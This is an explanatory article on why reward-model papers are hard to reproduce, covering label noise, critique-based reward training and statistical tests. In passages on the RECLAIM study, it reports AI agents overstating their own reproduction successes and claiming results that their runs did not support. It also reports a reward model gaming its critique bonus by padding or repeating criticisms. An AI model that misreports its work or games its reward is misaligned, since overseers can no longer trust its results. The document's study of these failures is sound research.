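Best-of-N evaluation checks only the final answer, so a process reward model can score higher by missing errors. A strict model may reject a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step, and so lose credit that a lenient model would get. Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with correct answers by hand and found faulty steps in a substantial share of them, and in a larger share on harder problems.

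ProcessBench contains 521 solutions of this kind. Math-Shepherd's own 7-billion-parameter model found the error in about 73 of them, and the Qwen team's finished model of the same size found it in about 290.

The team also found signs that some public process reward models had shifted from scoring each step to scoring the final answer. In four of them, the last step received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the answer, and the lowest score has the most influence on which solution is selected.

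The best rule for combining the step scores also depends on the labels. A score learned from Monte Carlo labels estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, so the last score covers the whole solution. Multiplying the scores lowers the result for longer solutions. Five steps at 0.9 give 0.59 and ten give 0.35, although both solutions have an estimated 90% chance of being right. In the team's tests, the last score worked best for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the minimum worked best for the others. The table above uses the product throughout, which puts the Monte Carlo models at a disadvantage.

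The evaluation doesn't explain everything. Choosing the most common of the eight answers, without any reward model, scores 66.2, higher than all four rows of the table. The team's finished 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.6. Better labels therefore help with best-of-8 selection, but much less than on ProcessBench.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues train the finished model on data selected by what they call consensus filtering. They keep a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge place the first error at the same step. If the labels place it at step 4 and the judge at step 2, they drop the solution.

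About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. Training on them gave roughly the same ProcessBench score as training on all 860,000 with the judge's labels. The filter also reduced a larger set from 3 million examples to 1.5 million.

The finished 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the 72-billion-parameter judge that helped filter its data scored 61.2. A model can outscore its judge if the two labelling methods tend to make different mistakes, because the filter then removes many of the mistakes of both. The finished model also beat the model trained on human labels by 17 points, though it was trained on far more data. Human step labels are therefore not essential for a good process reward model, but a group without them needs reference answers, a strong judge and a lot of computing.

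The filter also changed how hard and soft labels compared. They did about equally well on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. A group that compared the two on noisy data would have concluded that the choice doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter hard labels, counting a step as correct only if several of the eight runs succeeded, but the scores fell as they raised the threshold.

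### Correcting the labels instead

Filtering throws away at least half of the data. Xie and colleagues tried to correct the labels instead, in two stages:

1. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads each run that reached the right answer. If the run got there by revising the step in question, it counts as a failure for that step. In the multiplication example, all three successful runs would become failures, and the faulty step would get a 0.
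2. The group trains a process reward model on these labels and has it score every step. Where the score and the label differ by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label. If a step has a label of 0 but the model gives it 0.85, the new label is 0.85. The group repeats this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1.

The first stage deals with wrong steps that got good labels, and the second mainly with correct steps that got bad ones. The training data had 128,000 solutions with about a million steps, so the original labelling took around 8 million runs. The best-of-8 results here are averages over four benchmarks, using solutions generated by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

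| Training labels | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| After the first stage | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| After both stages | 57.4 | 75.9 |

The middle ProcessBench score is probably too low. The accuracies printed next to it imply a score of about 47, so the first stage may account for somewhat more of the gain than the table suggests. The paper also lists MATH-500, normally a test set, among the sources of its training problems. That could have inflated the results on MATH, but it wouldn't explain the rise from 19.9 to 42.8 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

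The large total gain of 27 points supports the claim that label noise, more than the training method, was limiting the model's performance. The labels may still contain errors, since after the first stage they disagreed with the human labels on about 30% of steps. The second stage can also introduce errors, because a model that is confidently wrong about some type of step will add that mistake to the labels.

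In best-of-8 selection, the improved model was no better than a majority vote, which scored 75.8. Its ProcessBench score was also well below the Qwen team's 73.5. Xie and colleagues attribute most of that gap to the amount of data, but the Qwen team also had a judge with ten times as many parameters and started from a different version of the base model.

### What if there are no reference answers?

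Both corrections still need reference answers. These are easy to find for school and competition mathematics, but a group working in another field may have problems that come without them. It could then use the most common answer from several attempts as the reference.

The majority-vote results in Zhang and colleagues' study give an idea of how well this would work. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct attempted each problem eight times, its most common answer was correct for 96.7% of GSM8K's school problems but only 44.4% of OlympiadBench's competition problems. Majority answers would therefore be nearly as good as real reference answers for the school problems, but more than half would be wrong for the competition problems. A wrong reference labels runs that reach the correct answer as failures and runs that make the popular mistake as successes.

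### Right verdicts with poor critiques

Generative reward models have a similar problem, since a model can choose the better answer for a bad reason. Training that rewards only the verdict, like the reinforcement learning stage of RM-R1, also rewards lucky guesses, and a random guess between two verdicts is correct half the time.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often correct verdicts came with flawed critiques on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset in which annotators also explain their choices. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1.

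"Flawed" here means that the critique didn't match the human one closely enough. A language model extracts the core points from both critiques and calculates an F1 score. If the annotator made two core points, the model made three, and they share one, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, which is below the required 0.5. A critique that finds a real fault the annotator didn't mention can therefore count as flawed, so the true rates may be lower.

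Wang and colleagues contrast this with mathematics, where they found that correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning. They explain that a model is unlikely to reach the right number by chance. Zhang and colleagues, however, found many correct answers with faulty steps. The two groups used different models and problems, and one checked with Gemini while the other checked by hand. It is therefore unclear how common the problem is in mathematics, but a correct final answer isn't a reliable sign of correct reasoning there either.

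### How RM-NLHF uses human critiques

RM-NLHF, the training method in Wang and colleagues' paper, adds a bonus for a good critique:

- An unreadable judgement gets −1.
- A wrong verdict gets 0, whatever the critique is like.
- A correct verdict gets 1, plus a bonus if the critique's F1 score is above 0.5.

Unlike RM-R1, the model can also learn from pairs on which all its verdicts are correct, because judgements with better critiques receive a higher reward.

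In training, GPT-5 mini calculates the F1 score by comparing critiques with human ones. On 49 critiques that the group labelled by hand, this score gave the right result for 42. When GPT-5 mini judged the critiques directly, without the human ones, it was right about only 24, no better than chance. The human critiques therefore add information that this model couldn't supply by itself.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs have human critiques. The group trains a second model, MetaRM, on those pairs to predict the reward from the question, the two answers and the generated critique, then uses it to estimate the bonus for the remaining pairs. Because the generative reward model's critiques change during training, the group updates MetaRM at every step.

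In a test with half of HelpSteer3's critiques removed, giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques did worse than ignoring the critiques altogether. Using the continually updated MetaRM did about as well as having all the critiques. Someone who rebuilds the method without MetaRM could wrongly conclude that human critiques are harmful.

### What do the critiques add?

The printed averages in Wang and colleagues' ablations overstate the gain. The average for the full 7-billion-parameter model leaves out one of the seven benchmarks, on which the model scored only 55.2, while the averages in the other rows include that benchmark.

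| Version of RM-NLHF | Printed average | Average over all seven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| No bonus for critiques | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Bonus even when the verdict is wrong | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| MetaRM also learns from pairs without critiques | 63.3 | 63.3 |

The bonus therefore adds 1.9 points, not 3.2. Wang and colleagues conclude from the last row that MetaRM works better when it learns only from human critiques, but with the corrected average the difference is just 0.1 points.

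RM-R1, built on the same base model, averages 57.6 on these benchmarks. RM-NLHF leads it by 5.8 points and keeps about two-thirds of that lead without the critique bonus, so most of the lead must come from other differences, such as the training data.

In another ablation, MetaRM's prediction completely replaced the reward for a correct verdict. The average score rose by 0.3 points for a Qwen base model but fell by 2.1 for a Llama one, so a reproduction that used only one of them would miss the difference.

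The critiques seem to matter more when the reward model is used to train a policy than they do on the benchmarks. The group trained one policy with RM-NLHF as the reward model and another with the version that learned only from verdicts. When four language models compared the two policies' answers, the RM-NLHF policy won 52% of the time, lost 39% and tied the rest.

The bonus also gave the model new ways to exploit the reward. When the group rewarded recall alone, the model wrote far too many criticisms, because more criticisms cover more of the annotator's points. With the F1 score, the model eventually learned to repeat the same criticism, so the group added a check for repetition to GPT-5 mini's instructions. A reimplementation based only on the formulas would lack this check.

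### EnGRICH and its 12,000 critiques

The training set in *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 60,000 pairs. Of these, 12,000 come from HelpSteer3 and include human critiques, while the other 48,000 record only which answer is better.

A strong language model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns each human critique into a short list of points that a good critique should cover. Two helper models learn from these lists. One writes such a list for any pair, and the other checks a critique against it. If a critique gets m points right, leaves out u and gets e wrong, its score is

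q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With three points right, one missing and one wrong, q is 6/9, or 0.67. This score is the bonus for a correct verdict. If all eight verdicts on a pair are wrong, the model revises one of its critiques, given the list of points but not which answer is better. If the revised verdict is correct, it replaces the original in training, so the model can learn from these pairs too.

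These are the averages over seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Reward for correct verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF, run by Li and colleagues | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH gains about 3 points over training on verdicts alone. In the Gemma ablations, applying the critique scores and guided revisions only to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques gave an average of 67.4, the same as using no critiques. The average rose only when the helper models extended the critiques to the other 48,000 pairs. The gain also depended on continuing to train the helper that writes the lists. When the group froze it after its initial training, the average fell to 66.7, slightly below training on verdicts alone.

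Part of the gain may come from Qwen3.7-Max, which wrote the lists and labelled the examples for the checker. Li and colleagues also increased the number of human critiques from 0 to 12,000 while keeping the pairs the same, and report that results improved steadily. This suggests the critiques matter, although each additional critique also brought more labels from Qwen3.7-Max.

The RM-NLHF row reports a reproduction, which found almost no benefit over verdict-only training. Scores were 0.3 points higher for one base model and 0.2 lower for the other, whereas Wang and colleagues' ablation found a gain of 1.9 points. The new runs used a third as many human critiques, different base models and a partly different set of benchmarks. They also trained only small add-on weights (LoRA adapters), not the base model itself. Any of these differences could explain the smaller gain, so the result isn't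 good evidence that RM-NLHF doesn't work, but it does suggest that the gain is easily lost when the setup changes.

### Comparing the kinds of auxiliary data

| Auxiliary data | Main cost | Availability to other groups | Tasks | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit tests | Writing tests and running code | Good for programming contests | Code | Faulty code passes a weak test |
| Reference answers | Low for existing problems | Good for mathematics | Questions with one checkable answer | Faulty reasoning reaches the right answer |
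| Human step labels | People read every step | PRM800K is public | Mathematics | Annotators overlook a mistake |
| Monte Carlo step labels | Many runs per step | Anyone with reference answers can make them | Same as reference answers | The label reflects later steps |
| Human critiques | People write out their reasons | HelpSteer3 is public | Almost any | Annotators leave out valid points |

Monte Carlo labels are the easiest of these to make from scratch, but they change the most when another group makes them, because they depend on the model that finishes the solutions. Publishing the labels avoids this problem. Distilled judgements like RM-R1's also depend on the model that produces them, so they should be published too.

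Human critiques cover the widest range of tasks but currently come from very few sources. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH both take all their human critiques from HelpSteer3, and EnGRICH uses the version that the RM-NLHF group processed. Wang and colleagues warn that these critiques may not suit people with other preferences, such as those in other regions or cultures. Neither RM-NLHF nor EnGRICH tests its method with critiques from a second set of annotators.

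## How can an implementation error be told apart from a weak method?

A low final score alone can't distinguish an implementation error from a weak method, so a group has to test the parts of its reproduction separately, comparing each with something the original authors reported or released. The tests below start with the quickest, so that a group can find an evaluation error before spending a week on training.

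| Test | If the result matches the paper | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Score the released checkpoint | The evaluation is probably right | The evaluation or the release is at fault, and the training method isn't in question |
| 2. Train the paper's own baseline | Everything the baseline and the method share is probably right, so the problem is in the new component | Implementation explanation, or different data or a different base model |
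| 3. Retrain from the released code, with several seeds | Implementation explanation, because the group's own code must differ from the release | The published run was lucky, the release is incomplete, or the method adds less than reported |
| 4. Compare intermediate quantities and learning curves | The two programs do the same thing, so the method explanation becomes more likely | Implementation explanation, and the first mismatch shows where to look |
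| 5. Restore one original component at a time | That component caused the shortfall | That component isn't the cause, at least not by itself |

If the authors released nothing, the group has to start with the baseline.

In one run from *RECLAIM*, the study of AI agents that reproduce machine-learning papers, an agent scored the released checkpoint of an object detector at 46.3, exactly the published figure. The agent had rewritten part of the scoring program to save memory, and had checked on 3,000 images that the new version gave identical results. Salunkhe and colleagues still count the run as a failure because the claim was about training the detector.

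The baseline test is often the most informative. For a new reward-model method, the baseline is usually the same base model trained on the same pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose a paper reports 72 for the baseline and 75 for the method, and a reproduction gets 67 and 70. The method still gains 3 points over the baseline, and something both models share, such as the chat template, has probably lowered both scores by 5 points. If the reproduction gets 72 and 72, the shared parts are fine, but the new component could be either badly coded or useless.

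A printed baseline is worth checking before trying to match it. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) presents PRISM, a training method that discourages reward models from relying on superficial features such as length or flattery. Its RewardBench table lists a Bradley-Terry model built on Llama 3 8B at 83.6 and PRISM, on the same base model, at 87.8. But the baseline's four section scores average 84.7, and another row with the same four scores gives 84.7 as the total, so PRISM's gain is 3.1 points instead of 4.2. The section scores of a 70-billion-parameter model listed at 86.3 average 88.8, which would put it above PRISM. The lower totals probably include RewardBench's older preference test sets.

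Retraining from released code is a fair test of a method only if the code does what the paper describes. Salunkhe and colleagues describe two releases where it didn't. In one, the training script converted the method's name to lower case while the model code checked for it in capitals, so the program never applied the method. In the other, the script accepted a setting called gamma, with a default of 0.9, but never passed it to the model, which used 0.5 without raising an error. After an agent fixed this, five training runs scored between 98.88 and 98.92, against a published 98.89. The published figure presumably came from a different version of the code.

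### Checks inside the program

A Bradley-Terry reward model offers several quantities to compare before training has finished: the number of pairs left after filtering, the tokens of a few examples, the position where the program reads the score, and the first value of the loss. If the output layer starts close to zero, both answers get nearly the same score, and the loss should start at about

−log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693

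A first loss value far from the expected one means that the loss or the output layer isn't what the group thinks it is. Swapped labels don't affect this value, because the loss for equal scores is the same either way, but they later cause preference agreement below 50% on correctly labelled pairs. Comparisons like these can also catch the differences between versions of Adam and the end-token errors that affected the rebuilds of OpenAI's models.

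Such checks can take very little compute. One of the agents in *RECLAIM* had to replace an attention routine that didn't run on its hardware, and the training loss became invalid. The agent found that the new routine used the opposite mask convention. After the correction, the loss matched the reference version at iteration 10 (7.98) and iteration 15 (6.27). This check used about a hundredth of a GPU-hour.

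Before changing a component, the group should check that the change will take effect. Another agent ran a program with an option on and then off, and got 2.8574% both times. Two results that agree to the last digit usually mean that the setting has no effect. Here, the program read the text "False" as true, so the option was always on. The agent noticed this but still reported that it had reproduced the paper's figure of 3.25% for the option switched off.

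Changing components one by one takes many training runs if the two versions differ in many ways. A group can save time by restoring half of the differences at once. If there are eight differences and only one matters, three rounds will find it (restoring four, then two, then one). This doesn't work if two differences matter only together.

If correcting a coding error restores the score, the implementation was at fault. If the score recovers only with the original preference data, the group also needs to train the baseline on those data before deciding between the two explanations. If the baseline improves just as much, the gain came from the data and the method is weak.

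### Crossing the method with the data

The cleanest way to separate a method from its data is to train both the baseline and the new method on both kinds of data. The scores in this example are invented:

| | Pairs only | Pairs and auxiliary data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 70 | 78 |
| New method | 71 | 80 |

The auxiliary data add 8 points to the baseline and 9 to the new method. The method adds 1 point on pairs alone and 2 with the auxiliary data. The total gain of 10 points has no single correct split between the data and the method, because the method helps slightly more with the auxiliary data.

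A paper that reports only the 70 and the 80 can present all 10 points as the gain from its method without misstating any number. But a group that rebuilds the method perfectly and trains it on pairs alone would get 71, 9 points short, and probably start looking for a bug that doesn't exist. If the paper had included the two missing scores, the group would have known to expect this result.

RM-R1 comes fairly close to a real version of this table. These are averages over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB for the 32-billion-parameter model:

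| | About 9,000 pairs | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts only | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| With reasoning | 79.2 | 81.2 |

Reasoning adds 2.6 or 3.8 points, and the additional pairs add 0.8 or 2.0. The comparison doesn't fully separate the method from its auxiliary data, because the models with reasoning also learn from judgements by Claude and o3. In addition, only the model in the last cell had reinforcement learning.

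Chen and colleagues also include a version that learned from the same judgements first and then from verdicts alone. It averaged 77.8, only 0.4 points above the model that never saw the judgements and 3.4 below the full RM-R1. Most of the gain therefore depends on the reinforcement learning stage, at least when training uses all the pairs.

PRISM is harder to assess because some of the cells are missing. It scored 71.0 on RM-Bench and the best competing model scored 70.1, but Ye and colleagues note that the competing models were trained on different datasets. The method itself also uses auxiliary data. The group ignores the detailed ratings in its training data, to reflect settings where they aren't available, but has GPT-4o rate answers from 0 to 10 for sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. A baseline that used the same GPT-4o ratings in a simpler way would show how much PRISM's own formula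 adds. Without GPT-4o, a rebuilt PRISM would have only rule-based features such as length and variety of vocabulary.

### Could the difference be chance?

Any accuracy has some sampling error. For an accuracy p on n pairs, the standard error is

√( p × (1 − p) / n )

For an accuracy of 75% on 985 pairs, the standard error is 1.4 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 2.7 points either way, from 72.3% to 77.7%. On a benchmark of this size, the method's gain of 1 or 2 points in the invented example could easily be chance, but the gain of 8 or 9 points from the auxiliary data could not.

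A reproduction can also look like a failure when the gap is within sampling error. An agent in *RECLAIM* tested SemCoT on 200 maths problems and got 39%, while the SemCoT paper reports about 46% on 300. If the two sets are independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is nearly 9 points, so the 7-point gap could be due to chance. The agent had 31 GPU-hours left and estimated that a run on the full set would take 2.1, but it did not do the run.

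When two reward models judge the same pairs, the interval for each model is the wrong tool for comparing them. Both face the same hard and easy pairs, so much of the error is common to both and cancels. What matters is the number of pairs on which only one of them is right. In both of these invented cases, model A gets 739 of 985 pairs right (75.0%) and model B gets 759 (77.1%):

| Pairs where | Models usually agree | Models often disagree |
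| --- | --- | --- |
| Both are right | 729 | 599 |
| Only A is right | 10 | 140 |
| Only B is right | 30 | 160 |
| Both are wrong | 216 | 86 |

McNemar's test, the standard paired test for this situation, uses only the two middle rows. If the models were equally good, each would win about half of these pairs. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 160 to 140 about 27%. B is clearly better on this kind of pair in the first case but not in the second, even though the published scores would be identical. A test that treated the two scores as independent would not detect a difference in either case.

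The paired test requires the result for every pair, but papers usually report only totals. A group comparing its model with a published score therefore has to use the wider, unpaired interval unless it can run the original checkpoint.

A paired test compares only two trained models. To compare two training methods, the group also has to account for the variation between seeds. OpenAI's rebuilt summarisation models varied by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, but two of Malik and colleagues' runs with identical settings were one point apart. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 0.8 points. In the first case of the table, the 95% interval for B's 2-point lead is ±1.3 points from the test pairs alone. Including seed variation widens it to ±2.5 points with one run per method, so the lead is no longer significant. With five runs per method, the interval would be about ±1.6 points, and the lead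 would be significant again. Changes in batch size can add as much as another point of noise.

PRISM's lead over its closest competitor of the same size is one result that needs these tests. PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, while GRM, an earlier method for the same problem, scored 87.0 with the same base model. The tables have no error bars, but RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, which gives each score an interval of about 1.2 points either way. The 0.8-point lead may be real, but someone who reproduced PRISM and got 87.0 would have no reason to suspect an error.

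### What goes wrong when AI agents reproduce papers

*RECLAIM* gives an unusually detailed record of how reproductions go wrong. But it covers machine learning in general, from image recognition to molecular simulation, so its results don't show how often reward-model papers fail to reproduce.

For each of the 100 papers, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the experiment that needed the least computation while still supporting the central claim, and fixed the target and a computing limit before any agent started. The target is usually a single number, and the result has to fall within 5% of it unless the paper states its own tolerance. The agents received the paper, its supplement and links to whatever the authors had released, but had to work out the exact configuration from the paper. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, then audited each run and traced the reported numbers back to the commands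 that produced them. Human graders scored the same runs without seeing the model's verdicts, and their verdicts agreed with the model's fairly well (an F1 score of 0.82 for successful reproductions).

The auditor confirmed 73 of the 400 attempts (18%) as successful. Across all four agents, the success rate was 23% with code, data and weights, 22% without weights and 10% without code. The agents' own reports were unreliable, listing 128 successes in total. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43, of which the auditor confirmed at most 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported fewer successes than it achieved.

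The group also gave most runs a label for the main thing that happened:

| Main outcome | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Reproduced | 72 |
| Ran the right experiment, but the result was outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking it against the paper | 63 |
| Ran a different experiment | 46 |
| Used the wrong model, dataset or test split | 38 |
| Stopped before producing a number | 31 |
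| Couldn't get the software to work | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Reported a number that came with the released code | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

(One confirmed reproduction is in the row for the wrong model or dataset.) In about three-quarters of the labelled failures, the problem was in how the agent worked. Only the 76 runs in the second row could be evidence about the papers, and even these are ambiguous.

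The clearest example of a rebuild without checks comes from a classification paper whose baseline scores 61.4% and whose new method scores 65.9%. MiniMax-M2.7 wrote its own version of the baseline, which scored 54.2%, and kept building on it. Its best score for the full method was 40.8%. The agent printed all these numbers side by side in its log but never closed the gap between its baseline and the paper's.

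The baseline was 7.2 points too low, which is more than the 4.5 points the method is supposed to add, so even perfect code for the new component would probably have missed the target. The full method also scored 13 points below the agent's own baseline. This suggests a second error in the new component, although the method might need a well-trained baseline to work. The total shortfall of 25 points is therefore hardly evidence against the paper.

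Successful agents tended to use the authors' main script (58 of 73 successes, against 160 of 299 labelled failures). When they had to rebuild something, they first compared it with a figure from the paper. Small trial runs made less difference (45 of the 73 successes, against 148 of the 299 failures), probably because a trial run mainly shows that the program doesn't crash.

A tolerance on the reported number can also be too loose to show whether the method works. The paper whose code never applied the method reports a perplexity of 25.76 with the method and 26.73 without it (lower is better). A tolerance of 5% allows anything up to 27.05, so the paper's own baseline would pass. After repairing the code, the agent got 24.93 with the method and 25.07 without it. The auditor accepted this as a reproduction and noted the smaller gain. For anyone deciding whether to use the method, the drop in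 gain from 0.97 to 0.14 is more important than the match, but it comes from a single seed and may not hold with other seeds.

### Who has to prove what?

Some researchers can argue that a failed reimplementation shows little about a method until the baseline matches the published one. Others can argue that if the method works only with unpublished settings, nobody has shown that it works as described.

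The MiniMax run and the reward model rebuilt without its unit tests are both good arguments for the first position. In the second case, whatever replaced the tests may cause the entire shortfall. But a matching baseline doesn't guarantee that the code for the new component is right, and strictly requiring a match can preserve a weak comparison from the original paper. In the perplexity example, the agent's baseline was better than the published one, and the method's advantage nearly disappeared. To match the paper, the agent would have had to make its baseline worse. It is better to require a baseline at least as good as the original.

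The second position is fair to readers, who have only the published description to work with. The authors know their settings and can publish them with little effort. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* cites an argument by Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) that researchers will optimise for publication as long as nothing rewards clarity. It also cites a 2019 study of recommender systems, which found less progress than papers had reported. If critics had to find every unpublished setting before anyone took their results seriously, overstated claims of progress could survive for years.

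However, an inadequate description doesn't mean that the method is weak. In one *RECLAIM* run, on a paper without released code, an agent programmed the paper's rule for updating the network's weights. After two passes over the data, the network classified 12% of images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. With PyTorch's standard optimiser it reached 83%. The agent's version multiplies each gradient by the learning rate twice. If the learning rate was 0.001, as in the agent's other runs, the steps were about a thousand times smaller than the standard optimiser's, so a higher learning rate might have solved the problem. Instead, the agent reported 89.3% from the standard optimiser as a successful reproduction of the published 79.0%, and the auditor disqualified the run.

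Unlimited tuning would make a claim impossible to refute. Six settings with five possible values each give 15,625 combinations, and a defender of the method can always name one that nobody has tried. Tuning also makes it easier to confirm a false claim. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if none of the settings matters. A group that tunes only the new method can therefore report a gain of that size even if the method is no better than the baseline.

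A limit agreed in advance deals with both problems. The group lists the settings it will try, gives the baseline as many runs as the method, selects on validation data, and asks the authors once for anything the paper omits. If the method still doesn't beat the baseline, the group can report that it found no gain within that limit. If the authors then supply a missing setting that works, the group can try the values on either side of it. The omission was minor if the gain holds at those values too, but if the gain disappears, the method works under narrower conditions than the paper claimed.

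Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for AI agents reproducing papers from the ICML conference, similarly requires the agents to identify a paper's claims before trying to reproduce them, and to keep a log as they work.

The results of that effort are a reason to be careful with a single attempt. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days and fully reproduced 266. For 242 papers, about one in nine, independent teams got conflicting results, so someone who saw only one of the attempts could have drawn the wrong conclusion. The rate must be at least as high among papers that more than one team tried.

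The two positions can be reconciled because they are about different claims. Authors should have to show that their method works as described, and a failed attempt to follow the description counts against them. Someone who says the method itself doesn't work is making a stronger claim, and needs a sound baseline and reasonable tuning to support it.

### What do reproducibility checklists secure?

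Checklists and reproducibility statements are good at getting authors to release materials, but much less useful for checking whether those materials match the paper or whether its comparison was fair.

RM-R1 has a thorough reproducibility statement. It lists where to find the training settings, computing requirements, prompts, evaluation scripts and the code that collected judgements from Claude and o3, and it promises exact versions for the outside models. Another group could start retraining with this information. But the statement doesn't mention repeated runs, and the main tables give one score per model, so a group that gets 90.8 on RewardBench instead of 91.4 can't tell from the paper whether the difference is ordinary variation between runs.

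A paper can correctly state that it reports all its settings and still omit information needed to repeat the work exactly. Ye and colleagues describe their settings in detail, including how the strength of the two penalties changes during training. They also explain that their program substitutes a rule-based score whenever a call to GPT-4o fails. Without the final scores, however, another group can't know which answers this affected, so it can't repeat the work exactly.

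Salunkhe and colleagues' classifier fully checked the releases of 687 papers, and 77% had both code and data available, so disclosure is now common in machine learning. The details are less complete, and only 20 of the 100 papers in the benchmark stated the computing time clearly enough to use directly. The misspelled method name and the unused gamma setting were both in public code, so checking only that code was available would not have caught them. Releasing code might even make authors describe their work less carefully in the paper, since they can assume that readers will check the code.

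Failed reproductions of reward models would be much easier to interpret if papers also included the score for each seed, the learning curves of both the baseline and the method, and the model's judgement on every test pair. For RewardBench, the judgements would fit in a file of 2,985 lines. Another group could then run a paired test against the original model and see which pairs its own model gets wrong.
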